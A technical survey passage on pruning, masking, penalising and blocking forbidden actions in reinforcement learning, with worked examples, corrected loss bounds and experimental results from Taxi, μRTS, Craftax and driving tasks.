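Pruning helps even an agent that acts at random, because a forbidden action has no effect no matter how the agent chose it. If a teacher forbids the wrong action in 10 of the combination lock's 20 states, the agent has to guess at only 10 steps, and random choices succeed about once in a thousand episodes instead of once in a million. But the teacher has to know which actions to forbid, and a mistaken list can make the goal unreachable, as it did in the corridor.

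### Fewer actions and fewer states

Part of the saving comes from having fewer actions to try in each state. In the grid where the goal is 13 moves away, forbidding one of the four moves everywhere cuts the samples that ε-greedy exploration needs from 4¹³, about 67 million, to 3¹³, about 1.6 million. A list of forbidden actions can save more samples when more of the actions are useless. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) describes a grid of nine rooms in which every action and state belongs to a category, and a signal marks actions that do not fit the state. Eliminating those actions helped a Q-learner more as the number of categories and the size of the grid grew.

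Pruning can also make whole states unreachable, which often saves more. Abel and colleagues demonstrated this early on with Taxi, a standard test task in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives them to their destination. They used a 10 by 10 grid with one passenger. Whenever the agent tried to drop the passenger anywhere but the destination, a program blocked the action, left the agent in the same state and gave it a reward of −0.01.

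If a wrong drop-off leaves the passenger in that cell, this rule cuts the number of states by a factor of 50. Without the rule, the taxi can be in any of 100 cells, and the passenger can be in the taxi or waiting in any of the 99 cells that are not the destination, which makes 10,000 states. With the rule, the passenger is either at the starting point or in the taxi, so only 200 states remain. The rule achieves this reduction by forbidding just one action in 99 states.

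Abel and colleagues tested the rule on a Q-learner that chose randomly 20 per cent of the time and on R-MAX, which builds a model of the task and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. Both collected substantially more reward with pruning, and R-MAX effectively solved the task after a few episodes. R-MAX probably gained more because it deliberately explores whatever it can reach, so without pruning it would have spent many episodes leaving the passenger in odd places. The experiment shows how much a good list of forbidden actions can help, but it covers only one small task and a rule that is certainly correct, so it doesn't show how often a teacher can write such a list.

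### A pruning rule for a teacher with rough estimates

In most tasks the teacher knows only roughly what each action is worth. Abel and colleagues propose a rule for this case in their third remark. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q̂(s, a) be the teacher's estimate. The advice error ε is the largest gap between the two. In each state, the teacher keeps every action whose estimate is within 2ε of the highest estimate and forbids the rest.

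An optimal action always survives. Let a* be an optimal action in some state and b the action with the highest estimate there. Then

Q̂(a*) ≥ Q*(a*) − ε ≥ Q*(b) − ε ≥ Q̂(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the bound on the teacher's error, and the middle step holds because a* is at least as good as b. A smaller margin would not be safe, because the teacher may underrate the best action by ε and overrate a slightly worse one by ε.

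The rule also limits how bad a surviving action can be. If a survives, then

Q*(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − ε ≥ Q̂(b) − 3ε ≥ Q̂(a*) − 3ε ≥ Q*(a*) − 4ε

so its true value is at most 4ε below the best.

In cell 33 of the lava grid, moving into the lava is 200.81 worse than the best move. A teacher whose estimates are off by up to 50 will still forbid it, because 4 × 50 is less than 200.81. The safe move that adds two steps is only 0.15 worse than the best, and the rule is certain to remove it only if the error is below 0.04. Rough estimates are therefore enough to rule out disastrous moves, but removing mediocre moves to speed up learning takes estimates almost as good as the ones the agent is trying to learn.

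### Small losses that repeat

Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's policy is never more than 4ε below optimal in value during training. Their proof does not establish this, because Q* gives the value of making one poor choice and then acting optimally, whereas the agent may make the same poor choice at every step.

A task with a single state shows the problem. One action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.6, and γ is 0.99. Always taking the better action yields a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The Q* of the worse action is 0.6 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.6, because Q* assumes that the agent switches to the better action immediately afterwards. If the teacher estimates 99.9 for the better action and 99.7 for the worse, each estimate is off by 0.1, so ε is 0.1. The estimates differ by 2ε, so neither action is forbidden. An agent that always takes the worse action gets a return of 0.6/(1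 − 0.99) = 60, and its loss of 40 is a hundred times the remark's bound of 0.4.

The correct bound follows from adding up the losses. Let D be the largest loss in value, over all states, of a policy that uses only surviving actions. Its current choice costs at most 4ε, and from the next state on it loses at most D, discounted by γ. So D ≤ 4ε + γD, which gives

D ≤ 4ε/(1 − γ)

In the example this is 0.4/0.01 = 40, exactly what the agent loses, so no smaller general bound is possible.

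The pruned list has a weaker guarantee than the teacher's first choice. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20 here, a result restated in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019). The longer list is still useful because the agent can discover when the teacher's first choice is wrong. An agent that keeps learning may end up with no loss, so the list's larger bound matters mainly early in training, or if learning stops too soon.

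A teacher who wants to limit the total loss has to set a stricter limit on the loss from each choice. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out such a rule for systems that offer a doctor several treatments and let the doctor choose. They set the allowed loss as a percentage of the best value. The equivalent rule for a fixed allowance Δ keeps an action only if its Q* is within (1 − γ)Δ of the best. With γ = 0.99, limiting the total loss to 0.4 means each choice can lose at most 0.004, which rules out the action that gives a reward of 0.6.

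This rule assumes exact values. If the estimates are off by up to 0.1, the teacher cannot detect a gap of 0.004, and no rule can guarantee both keeping the best action and limiting the total loss to 0.4. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the teacher estimates a value of 99.9 for both. Forbidding either one could remove the best action, but allowing both means the agent could get a return of 80 when 100 was possible.

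The per-choice limit can also be stricter than necessary, since an agent may never meet the same choice twice. A designer can try to allow more actions, but has to check them together. If the allowance is 5, and each of two successive decisions has an alternative that loses 3, either alternative is acceptable alone but the pair loses 6. Song and Marrero (2026) prove in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* that finding the best list of allowed actions that stays within the allowance is NP-hard when some actions count for more than others, even if the designer knows the task exactly.

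A finished list is much easier to check if the designer has a model of the task. Milani Fard and Pineau find the lowest total reward the list allows by reversing the sign of every reward and computing the best policy that uses only permitted actions. In the one-state task, the reversed rewards are −1 and −0.6 and the best total is −60, so the lowest total under the original rewards is 60. Song and Marrero add that an agent cannot do worse than this by randomising or by choosing differently when it returns to a state. The bound therefore also holds while an agent is still learning.

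If the model is uncertain, even the check becomes NP-hard in general, so Song and Marrero compute upper bounds on the loss instead. They applied the method to models of blood pressure treatment that represent about 32 million adults with more than one suitable treatment. With an allowed loss of 0.03 years of healthy life, or about 11 days, they could offer 93.6 per cent of these people a choice of treatments and guarantee that the loss stayed within the limit under every forecast they considered. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their construction met the limit for only 0.2 per cent of them.

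### Rules of the task and symbolic knowledge

The safest way to choose which actions to forbid is to follow the rules of the task, because forbidding an illegal move cannot remove a good one. In chess, the program that runs the game can list every legal move in a position. *VAM* (2026) narrows this list further to control which moves a language model tries over repeated attempts, but this narrowing can exclude the best move.

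The designer often knows the rules, but the agent sees only an image and cannot tell which rule applies. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in puzzles such as Sudoku. The designer writes a precondition for each action in formal logic. For example, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if the same row and column contain no 1. A neural network learns to read the board from the image, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible readings, such as two digits in one cell. The agent takes the most probable reading, checks the preconditions against it and masks every action whose precondition fails.

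The network learns to read the board without labelled digits. Its only feedback is whether a move broke a rule, and the preconditions extend this feedback to related moves. After training on a single bad move, the method lowered the probability of four actions, while a method that penalized violations lowered only the probability of that move.

Han and colleagues compared the method with six others on 16 puzzles, using five random seeds for each. On a 5 by 5 Sudoku with handwritten digits, the method broke a rule in 2.5 per cent of episodes. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, broke one in every episode, and the best of the other methods did so in 54 per cent. The average final reward was 0.8 for the method and −2.2 for PPO. PPO had no access to the preconditions, so the comparison with PPO mostly measures the value of knowing the rules.

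The method makes more mistakes at first, because the network has not yet learned to recognize what is on the board. It also assumes that the rules are correct, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work. Compiling the rules into a circuit can take a lot of computation, since the circuit may grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, although the designer has to compile them only once.

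### Fixed and state-dependent limits in driving

A designer can also forbid actions that are physically possible but rarely sensible. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car whose steering ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They compared this full range with three restrictions:

- The fixed list allowed only the five settings from −0.2 to 0.2.
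- The dynamic mask allowed only settings within 0.2 of the current one.
- The relative scheme replaced the settings with five changes to the steering, from −0.2 to 0.2.

They measured how many training steps each agent took to reach 60 per cent of the best average reward that any of their agents achieved. They then tested each agent in five episodes on each of 11 routes. Their success rates correspond to these totals:

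| Steering choices | Training steps to target | Test episodes completed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 1.88 million | 35 |
| Fixed list | 1.41 million | 35 |
| Dynamic mask | 2.75 million | 35 |
| Relative changes | 1.02 million | 43 |

The dynamic mask and the relative scheme allow nearly the same movements of the wheel, yet the agent learned slowest with the mask and fastest with the relative scheme. Reducing the number of permitted actions therefore does not by itself guarantee faster learning. The difference probably comes from how the agent represents its actions. Under the relative scheme, "steer slightly further left" is the same action whatever the current angle, so what the agent learns about it in one state applies in others. Under the mask, the agent has to learn about each of the 11 settings separately and sees only some of them at a time.

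The 55 test episodes provide less evidence than 55 independent trials would, because the agents always took their most probable action and most of the success rates correspond to passing or failing whole routes. The lead of eight episodes therefore amounts to fewer than two routes. With a wider steering range of −1 to 1, the relative scheme completed only 20 episodes.

### Learning the list during training

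If nobody can write a list of forbidden actions in advance, the agent may be able to learn it. The agent in *Learn What Not to Learn* did this in Zork, a text adventure game that reports when it cannot parse a command. But according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, earlier methods of this kind did not determine how much harm mistakes in the learned list cause.

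Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, calculate how much an agent loses by having to learn a list, in a simplified case. They are motivated by tasks such as designing a building, where checking whether one change breaks a constraint may take a long simulation. They describe each pair of state and action with d known numbers, called features. An action is allowed if its score, a weighted sum of these features, is positive. The agent does not know the weights, but it learns the exact score of each action it tries. Trying a forbidden action ends the episode with no further reward.

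Because the scores are exact, each attempt gives the agent one equation for the d unknown weights. If a new action's features are a linear combination of the features of actions it has already tried, the agent can calculate the new action's score without trying it. An agent that avoids every action it can calculate to be forbidden therefore makes at most d mistakes, however many states there are.

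This leads to bounds on regret. Suppose an episode has H steps, each paying at most 1, and training lasts T episodes. Reboul and colleagues first study an optimistic agent, which assumes the most favourable list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best plan under that list. Its expected regret is at most

H × min(T, d)

They also construct a task in which any algorithm can have an expected regret of at least

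(H/4) × min(T, d − 1)

With 20 steps, 41 features and at least 41 episodes, the upper bound is 820 and the lower bound is 200. The lower bound comes from a task with a row of doors, only one of which is allowed. The agent can only guess which one, and it loses a whole episode's reward each time it guesses wrong.

Up to a constant factor, then, no method beats optimism in the worst case, but in other tasks optimism can waste a lot of reward. Suppose some of the doors lead to a long corridor that gives a reward of 1 per step, and at its end the agent can test any door's score. A failed test there loses at most 2 compared with the best possible episode, while opening a forbidden door at the start loses all 20. The optimistic agent never goes to the corridor on purpose, because it assumes that the next untried door is the right one, which would give slightly more reward than the corridor.

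Reboul and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans its exploration. The agent uses only actions it knows to be allowed until it chooses to test an uncertain one, and it receives an imaginary bonus for reaching such a test. The bonus is the smallest that makes exploring look as good as the most optimistic plan. In the example with the doors, this agent finds the corridor and then tests the remaining doors efficiently from its far end. But the advantage depends on the task. In 1,000 randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, the two methods performed similarly when they started with no information about the list, and planning was only slightly better as the number of features grew.

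Reboul and colleagues also object to the usual approach of giving forbidden actions a negative reward. One attempt shows whether an action is allowed, but rewards are often noisy, so a learner that receives both as one number has to average over many attempts. They blame this for the "terrible performance" of penalties for learning a mask. Their experiments do not test this objection, because they include no penalty method. The objection is strongest when the penalty is small compared with the noise. A penalty of −200 in the lava grid is clear after one fall, at least for a tabular agent.

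Reboul and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, when the agent must also learn the rewards and transitions, the regret from learning the list is added to the ordinary regret rather than multiplying it. But the agent can still attempt forbidden actions up to d times while it learns. That is acceptable in a design program, but not if one attempt could injure someone. In that case, a person can block the attempts and train a classifier on the person's decisions.

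### When the list is wrong, empty or out of date

Abel and colleagues' rule protects the best action only if the teacher does not underestimate ε, the bound on the error in its value estimates. Suppose two actions in a one-state task pay 1 and 0.95, so with γ = 0.99 their true values are 100 and 99.95. The teacher estimates them as 99.9 and 100.05, so each estimate is off by 0.1, but it sets ε to 0.05. The estimates differ by 0.15, which is more than 2ε, so the teacher forbids the better action. The agent then earns a return of 95 instead of 100 for as long as the ban lasts. With the correct ε of 0.1, both actions would have been allowed. A teacher unsure of ε should choose a larger value, which leaves more actions to explore but is less likely to remove the best one.

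Fixed lists carry the same risk if the designer makes them too short. Delavari and colleagues also tried lists with only three steering settings, and these agents did worse in training than the one with five. The team thinks this was because the car could no longer manoeuvre well enough.

A list that comes from the rules of a task can also leave the agent with no action at all. The rule based on estimates avoids this because it always allows the action with the highest estimate. In a 2 by 2 puzzle in which each row and column must contain a 1 and a 2, the agent may legally put a 1 in the top left cell and then a 2 in the bottom right. The top right cell now has a 1 in its row and a 2 in its column, so no digit is allowed there, and the same is true of the bottom left cell. A mask would then have to divide by a total probability of zero, and the pruning loop would run forever.

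The designer needs a fallback for when no safe action remains, such as ending the episode or handing control to a simpler system. Delavari and colleagues describe a lane-changing system by Krasowski and others that switches to adaptive cruise control in this case. Looking further ahead is better where possible, because the designer can then forbid moves that lead to a dead end.

If a state has no acceptable action, repairing only that state's list may not be enough. Song and Marrero's quick method for building a list accepts each action on the assumption that every later state can still reach a target value. That assumption fails for every state that can lead to the one with the empty list. Their method then discards all the lists and falls back on a single cautious policy, which it has to check separately.

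Finally, a correct list can go out of date. Suppose the taxi program had stored its forbidden drop-offs as a table of cells. If the next passenger wanted to go somewhere else, the table would block the only drop-off that completes the trip. A rule that forbids drop-offs "anywhere but the passenger's destination" would remain correct. Rules that refer to the purpose of the task tend to stay correct longer than tables of individual states, but the agent or the program then has to know the relevant facts, such as the destination.

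An old list can still be useful if the designer knows roughly how far the correct list may have drifted from it. Reboul and colleagues had the agent start by treating every list within a set distance of the old one as possible. Both the optimistic and the planning agent then had much lower regret than when they started from nothing, and the planning agent now did clearly better than the optimistic one except in the tasks with the fewest features. The planning agent can use actions it knows are still allowed to reach places where testing the others loses little reward. As the possible drift grew, fewer actions were certain at the start, and the planning agent's lead shrank.

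## Masking, blocking or penalising a forbidden action

A forbidden action can be masked, penalised or blocked, and the choice determines what the agent experiences when it would have picked that action. With a mask it experiences nothing, with a penalty it loses reward, and with blocking it observes the result of a different action or of standing still. In the corridor, blocking with a penalty took only 50% longer than masking, but that agent had a separate table entry for every cell. The gap can be far larger for a neural network, which may then depend on the mask.

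### What a mask does to the gradient

Masks became common before anyone had closely studied how they affect learning. Reboul and colleagues trace the practice to graphics processors, which work fastest when every state has the same set of actions. The program computes a score for every action, and the mask cancels those that do not apply. Systems that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied on masks. The Dota 2 system had a list of 1,837,080 actions, and a randomly chosen one was usually impossible. Both systems' designers described the mask in only a few sentences.

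Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out the effect with a task that has one decision and four actions. Any action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The policy has one parameter per action, its score, and all four scores start at 1.0, so softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. After each choice, a policy gradient method changes every score in proportion to

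return × (1 if the agent chose that action, otherwise 0, minus the action's probability)

If the agent chooses the first action, the four changes are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

If the third action is forbidden, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and choosing the first action now gives changes of 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third score doesn't change, so the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action.

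The gradient is still correct even though the mask, which is outside the network, alters the choice of action. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the parameters. In any given state, the mask either passes a score through unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, with slopes of 1 and 0. The masked policy is therefore an ordinary policy with the same parameters, and the changes above follow its true gradient. They improve the agent's choices only among the actions the mask allows, so how well it can perform depends on the quality of the list.

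The same example shows what goes wrong if the code draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the changes from the unmasked ones, a mistake Huang and Ontañón call "naive invalid action masking". Every action earns 1, so no policy is better than another and the changes should average to zero. They do when both steps use the mask, since the first score rises by 0.67 a third of the time and falls by 0.33 otherwise. With the mistake, the third score falls by 0.25 every time and the other three rise by 0.08 on average. If every action earned −1 instead, the signs would flip and each update would raise the forbidden action's score. The mistake is easy to make in PPO, which computes the probabilities again when it updates the network.

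Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning needs the mask in two places. The agent has to choose among permitted actions, and its update has to take the highest Q-value in the next state from permitted actions only. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, γ is 1, and the permitted actions in the next state have Q-values of −5 and −6. A masked action there still has its starting value of 0 because the agent has never tried it. Without the second mask, the update target is −1 + 0 = −1 instead of the correct −1 − 5 = −6. The agent then heads for states where it has the most forbidden actions.

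### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

A large enough penalty can lead to the same optimal policy as a mask. *VAM*'s formulation for language models ends an attempt with a fixed penalty when the model takes an action outside the mask. A finite penalty makes the mask a soft constraint, which becomes a hard mask as the penalty approaches infinity. This equivalence applies to the optimal policy, not to how long an agent takes to learn it.

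Huang and Ontañón measured the difference in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 each time its worker picked up resources and 1 each time it returned them to a base, in games of at most 200 steps. Each order had eight parts, including the map cell of the unit to command, the type of action and the cell of any unit to attack. The largest map, 24 by 24 cells, allowed more than three billion possible orders. Usually only two units could take orders, so a cell chosen at random held one of them about once in 290 attempts, compared with once in eight on the 4 by 4 map.

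The mask covered only the cells of the commanding and attacked units, so the agent could still give impossible orders in other ways. Huang and Ontañón compared it with penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 for each invalid order. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting. The table gives the average score over the last ten games, and for penalties it shows the best of the four sizes:

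| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask in training, none in testing | Naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

The masked agents reached a score of 40 after 9 to 18 per cent of the training, even though the largest map had more than a thousand times as many possible orders as the smallest. They usually found their first reward within 400 steps, or about two games.

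Results depended on the size of the penalty even on the smallest map, where agents scored 40 with a penalty of −0.01, 30 with −0.1 and nothing with −1. An untrained agent there picks an invalid unit seven times out of eight, so at −1 it loses about 175 points per game, while a perfect harvest is worth only 40. Its quickest way to improve is to find one order that avoids the penalty and repeat it. On the larger maps, most of the agents trained with a negative penalty learned to pick valid units but didn't gather anything with them.

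Slow discovery of the first reward explains only part of this. On the 10 by 10 map, the penalised agents found that reward after 2 to 3 per cent of the training, but still scored at most 0.5 points after the rest of it.

The naive mask did surprisingly well. On the smallest map, it even led an agent to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. An incorrect gradient can evidently still improve the policy, at least in a task where nearly all the rewards are positive. But the policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map the agents needed 49 per cent of the training to reach a score of 40, compared with 18 per cent with the correct mask.

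The experiment used one simple task and four seeds. The masked agent was told which actions were forbidden, while the penalised agent had to work this out from the map, so the comparison measures the value of that information. It accounted for almost all of the masked agent's score on every map larger than the smallest, but the experiment could not show why the penalised agents failed to catch up.

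### How a penalty spreads to states where the action is needed

In March 2026 Zabounidis and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. For example, an agent might start in a corridor that ends at a staircase, where the action "descend" works only on the staircase and wastes a step everywhere else. As the agent practises in the corridor, it learns to descend less and less often there. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, "descend" also becomes less likely on the staircase before the agent has reached it, so the agent hardly ever tries the action it needs when it arrives.

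Suppose, for example, that the network describes each state by two numbers, (1, 0) for the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) for the staircase. It scores an action by multiplying each number by that action's corresponding weight and adding the results. If training in the corridor lowers the first weight for "descend" by 5, the score falls by 5 in the corridor. It also falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4 on the staircase, because both states have a non-zero first number. If all 43 actions were equally likely at the start, the probability of "descend" falls from 2.3 per cent to about 0.04 per cent on a staircase the agent has never seen.

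Zabounidis and colleagues turn this into a bound for networks whose scores are weighted sums of shared features. Let n be the number of actions, all equally likely at first, and let K be the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score in the unvisited state. Then the action's probability there is at most

e^(−K) / n

The changes in the actions' scores always add up to zero, so when one score falls by K, the others rise by K in total. Because the exponential function curves upwards, these changes never bring the sum of the exponentials in the softmax below its starting level. With 43 actions, a fall of 5.5 brings the action's probability below one in 10,000. The result holds only if the action is worse than some valid alternative in every state visited so far, and the features of the unvisited state overlap with those of the states where the agent has been learning.

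Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound does not show a rate that fast. Each step lowers the action's score in proportion to how likely the action still is in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rarer. If nothing else changes, the action's probability in those states falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, which is slower than exponential decay but still enough to cause the damage.

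Designers often add entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices random, which works against suppression. If β is the weight of the bonus and r_max the largest reward for a step, Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor for the probability of

e^(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

This floor is very low at ordinary settings. Huang and Ontañón used γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, and with a largest reward of 1 these values give a floor of e^(−10,000). A floor of 1 per cent would need a β of about 22, at which the bonus for randomness would far outweigh the task reward. The bonus should help more in practice, because the formula assumes the strongest possible push against the action. The argument for the floor is also less rigorous for states the agent hasn't visited, because the bonus acts directly only in visited states. A mask avoids the trade-off because a forbidden action's score receives no push.

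Zabounidis and colleagues tested the explanation in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid at any moment. The game ignores invalid actions without penalising them, but the wasted steps were enough to discourage an unmasked agent from descending. Within 50 million steps, its probability of descending when it could fell from 2.3 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. The probability stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million steps, which kept the agent out of the deeper levels. With a mask, it stayed between about 50 and 100 per cent.

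The same thing happened in a MiniHack task in which the agent passes through five rooms to reach a staircase. The probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 9 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. With the largest of three network designs, unmasked agents reached the maximum score after 84 per cent of the training and masked agents after 63 per cent, though the four runs of each varied a lot.

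Unmasked agents recover once they have come across enough staircases. After a billion steps in Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, it scored slightly higher without the mask, although the other two network designs did slightly better with it. The gap was much larger in μRTS, where training was 2,000 times shorter and a random choice was far less likely to be valid. A mask mainly saves the time an agent would spend relearning actions it has wrongly given up, and a designer with a fast simulator may have that time to spare. On a physical robot, or in any task where each step takes a lot of time or money, the agent may never recover.

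### Taking the mask away

An agent trained with a mask has no reason to learn which actions are valid. In μRTS, agents tested without their mask kept between 43 and 84 per cent of their score, but picked empty cells in 64 to 165 of the 200 steps in a game. They still did far better than penalised agents on every map except the smallest. Huang and Ontañón concluded that masked agents can still produce useful behaviour without the mask.

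Later results without the mask are much worse. All three network designs in Craftax scored −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so these agents apparently died without achieving anything. In the MiniHack task, scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. The μRTS mask covered only two of an order's eight parts, which may be why losing it mattered less. A wasted order also does little harm in a harvesting task with no enemy attacking.

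The network's internal features help explain the collapse. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. Under a mask, the correlation between the two stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training. The mask already separated the two kinds of state, so the network barely learned to tell them apart.

Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask. A small extra output for each action estimates the probability that the action is valid, and is trained against the true mask. The agent still uses the true mask to choose actions during training. Later it can use the predictions instead, treating an action as valid if its estimated probability is above one half. With this training, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

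Which mistakes the predictor makes matters more than how many. Zabounidis and colleagues report an accuracy of 99 per cent, but with 43 actions that can still mean an error in about a third of all states. Ruling out an action the agent would never take is harmless, while ruling out "descend" on a staircase is not. They therefore give each error a weight according to how much it would change the agent's choices. For the largest network in Craftax, the scores were:

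| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor, all actions weighted equally | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and predictor, errors weighted by effect | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With the weighted predictor, the agent recovers only to about the level of one that never had a mask. It loses more than five points when it switches from the true mask to its own predictions, because it has never had to act on its own errors. A designer who knows that no mask will be available later, and who can train for a billion steps, gains little in final score by masking. The predictor still helps the agent keep using its rare actions throughout training, and people can inspect and correct its predictions. It also raised the largest network's score with the true mask from 45.6 to 48.8, although the two smaller networks did no better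 or slightly worse.

In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) put the same knowledge directly into the policy. Their agent decides the order in which a factory's machines process jobs. They distinguish masks for scheduling rules, such as finishing one operation before starting the next, from masks for machine breakdowns. It is useful for the agent to learn the rules, but it should not learn to avoid a machine that happens to be broken today. They use an ordinary mask for breakdowns, and for the rules they add a term to the training objective proportional to the total probability the policy gives to invalid actions.

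In the four-action example, with a weight of 1 on this term, a step lowers the forbidden action's score by 0.19 and raises each of the others by 0.06. The code must compute the term from the unmasked probabilities, since the masked ones are already zero. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this term works without the agent ever trying the action. But it lowers the scores of invalid actions in visited states through shared parameters, the process Zabounidis and colleagues blame for suppression. A separate predictor does not change the action scores, so it looks like the safer choice when an action is rarely valid but essential.

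### When a program replaces the agent's action

Blocking raises a different problem, because the action the agent chose differs from the one that took effect. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with another. They showed that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa learn as if the interruptions did not exist, while ordinary Sarsa takes them into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to almost any change to an agent's actions.

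A modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual description of a decision problem. The function gives the probability that each action takes effect, given the state and the agent's policy. It can describe a list of permitted actions, a human override, a worn motor or the errors from compressing a network to fit a smaller chip.

Take a delivery cart that can use a side road, which earns 0.6, or a main road, where it then picks a speed. Going fast earns 1, medium earns 0.7 and slow earns 0.3. A limiter on the main road turns "fast" into "slow" nine times out of ten, so choosing "fast" earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 on average. Without discounting, the cart ends up doing the following:

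| Learning method | Action it learns from | What it ends up choosing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | Main road, fast | 0.37 |
| Sarsa, next action drawn from its own policy | Executed | Main road, fast | 0.37 |
| Sarsa, next action as executed | Executed | Side road | 0.6 |
| Direct search for the highest total reward | Neither | Main road, medium | 0.7 |
| Q-learning | Chosen | Main road, medium | 0.7 |

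When Q-learning learns from executed actions, it updates the value of "fast" only from trips on which the cart went fast, so that value is 1. The update uses the value of the best action on the main road, as if the cart will be free to take it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning trained this way converges to the values of the unmodified task.

What Sarsa learns depends on whether its update uses the next action drawn from the agent's policy or the one executed, which are the same in an ordinary task. If the update uses the action drawn from the policy, Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. If it uses the executed action, the agent learns that the main road is worth only 0.37 and takes the side road. This version accounts for modifications in later steps but not in the current one, so an agent already on the main road would still choose "fast". It does not always converge,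 because in some tasks no policy is consistent with its own values.

Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt fully to modifications. They try whole policies and keep those with higher total reward, without tracing rewards to individual actions. The two forms of Sarsa behave differently even though both are on-policy. This refutes researchers' earlier suspicion that on-policy methods take modifications into account and off-policy methods ignore them.

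The right response depends on the purpose. If the limiter is there only for training, the cart should learn what its actions do without it, but if a worn motor causes the change, the cart should learn to act with that motor.

The convergence results also require every action to be executed again and again in every state, which a strict ban prevents. If the limiter replaces "fast" every time and the agent learns from executed actions, the value of "fast" never changes. With a starting value of 0, the cart settles on medium speed and earns 0.7, but with a starting value of 1.5, it chooses "fast" forever and earns 0.3. High starting values help a Q-learner explore, but they work poorly with this kind of blocking.

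### Reporting the chosen or the executed action

A program that replaces actions can run with any agent, as Abel and colleagues intended, but what the agent learns depends on its learning algorithm and on whether that algorithm receives the chosen action or the executed one. In their schema, the agent receives only the action it chose, so it always attributes the outcome to that action, even when the program has replaced it.

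In the lava grid, replacing a forbidden action can teach the agent to value it. Suppose a program replaces "right" in cell 33 with the best move, and the agent credits the result to "right". "Right" then acquires a value of 0.81, the same as the best move, and an agent that later runs without the program may well walk into the lava. If the program also deducts 1 each time, the value becomes −0.19 and the agent learns to avoid the move. If the agent instead learns from the executed action, "right" keeps its starting value, so whether the agent favours it depends on how the designer initialised the table.

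Learning from executed actions causes a further problem for policy gradient methods. In the four-action example, suppose a program replaces the third action with the first. The first action is then executed half the time, though the policy gives it a probability of only 0.25. If the agent updates as though it had chosen the executed action, the first score rises by 0.25 on average and the third falls by 0.25, even though all the actions give the same reward. The naive mask causes the same error. Learning from the chosen action avoids this error, because the program then behaves like part of the environment. This works only if the replacement depends on nothing about the agent except its choice in the current state, which rules out programs that inspect the whole policy.

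Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. A safety check replaced unsafe actions with either a random safe action or the nearest safe one. The agents learned from the action they chose, the chosen action with a penalty, the action executed in its place, or both the penalised and the executed action. With either replacement, agents that learned from the chosen action with a penalty earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions. On average, they also outperformed agents with no safety check.

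Learning from the executed action helped only when the program picked the nearest safe action, and lowered performance when it picked a random one. Krasowski and colleagues expected this kind of learning to suit off-policy methods better than on-policy ones. The averages combine both kinds of method, so they don't show whether this is true.

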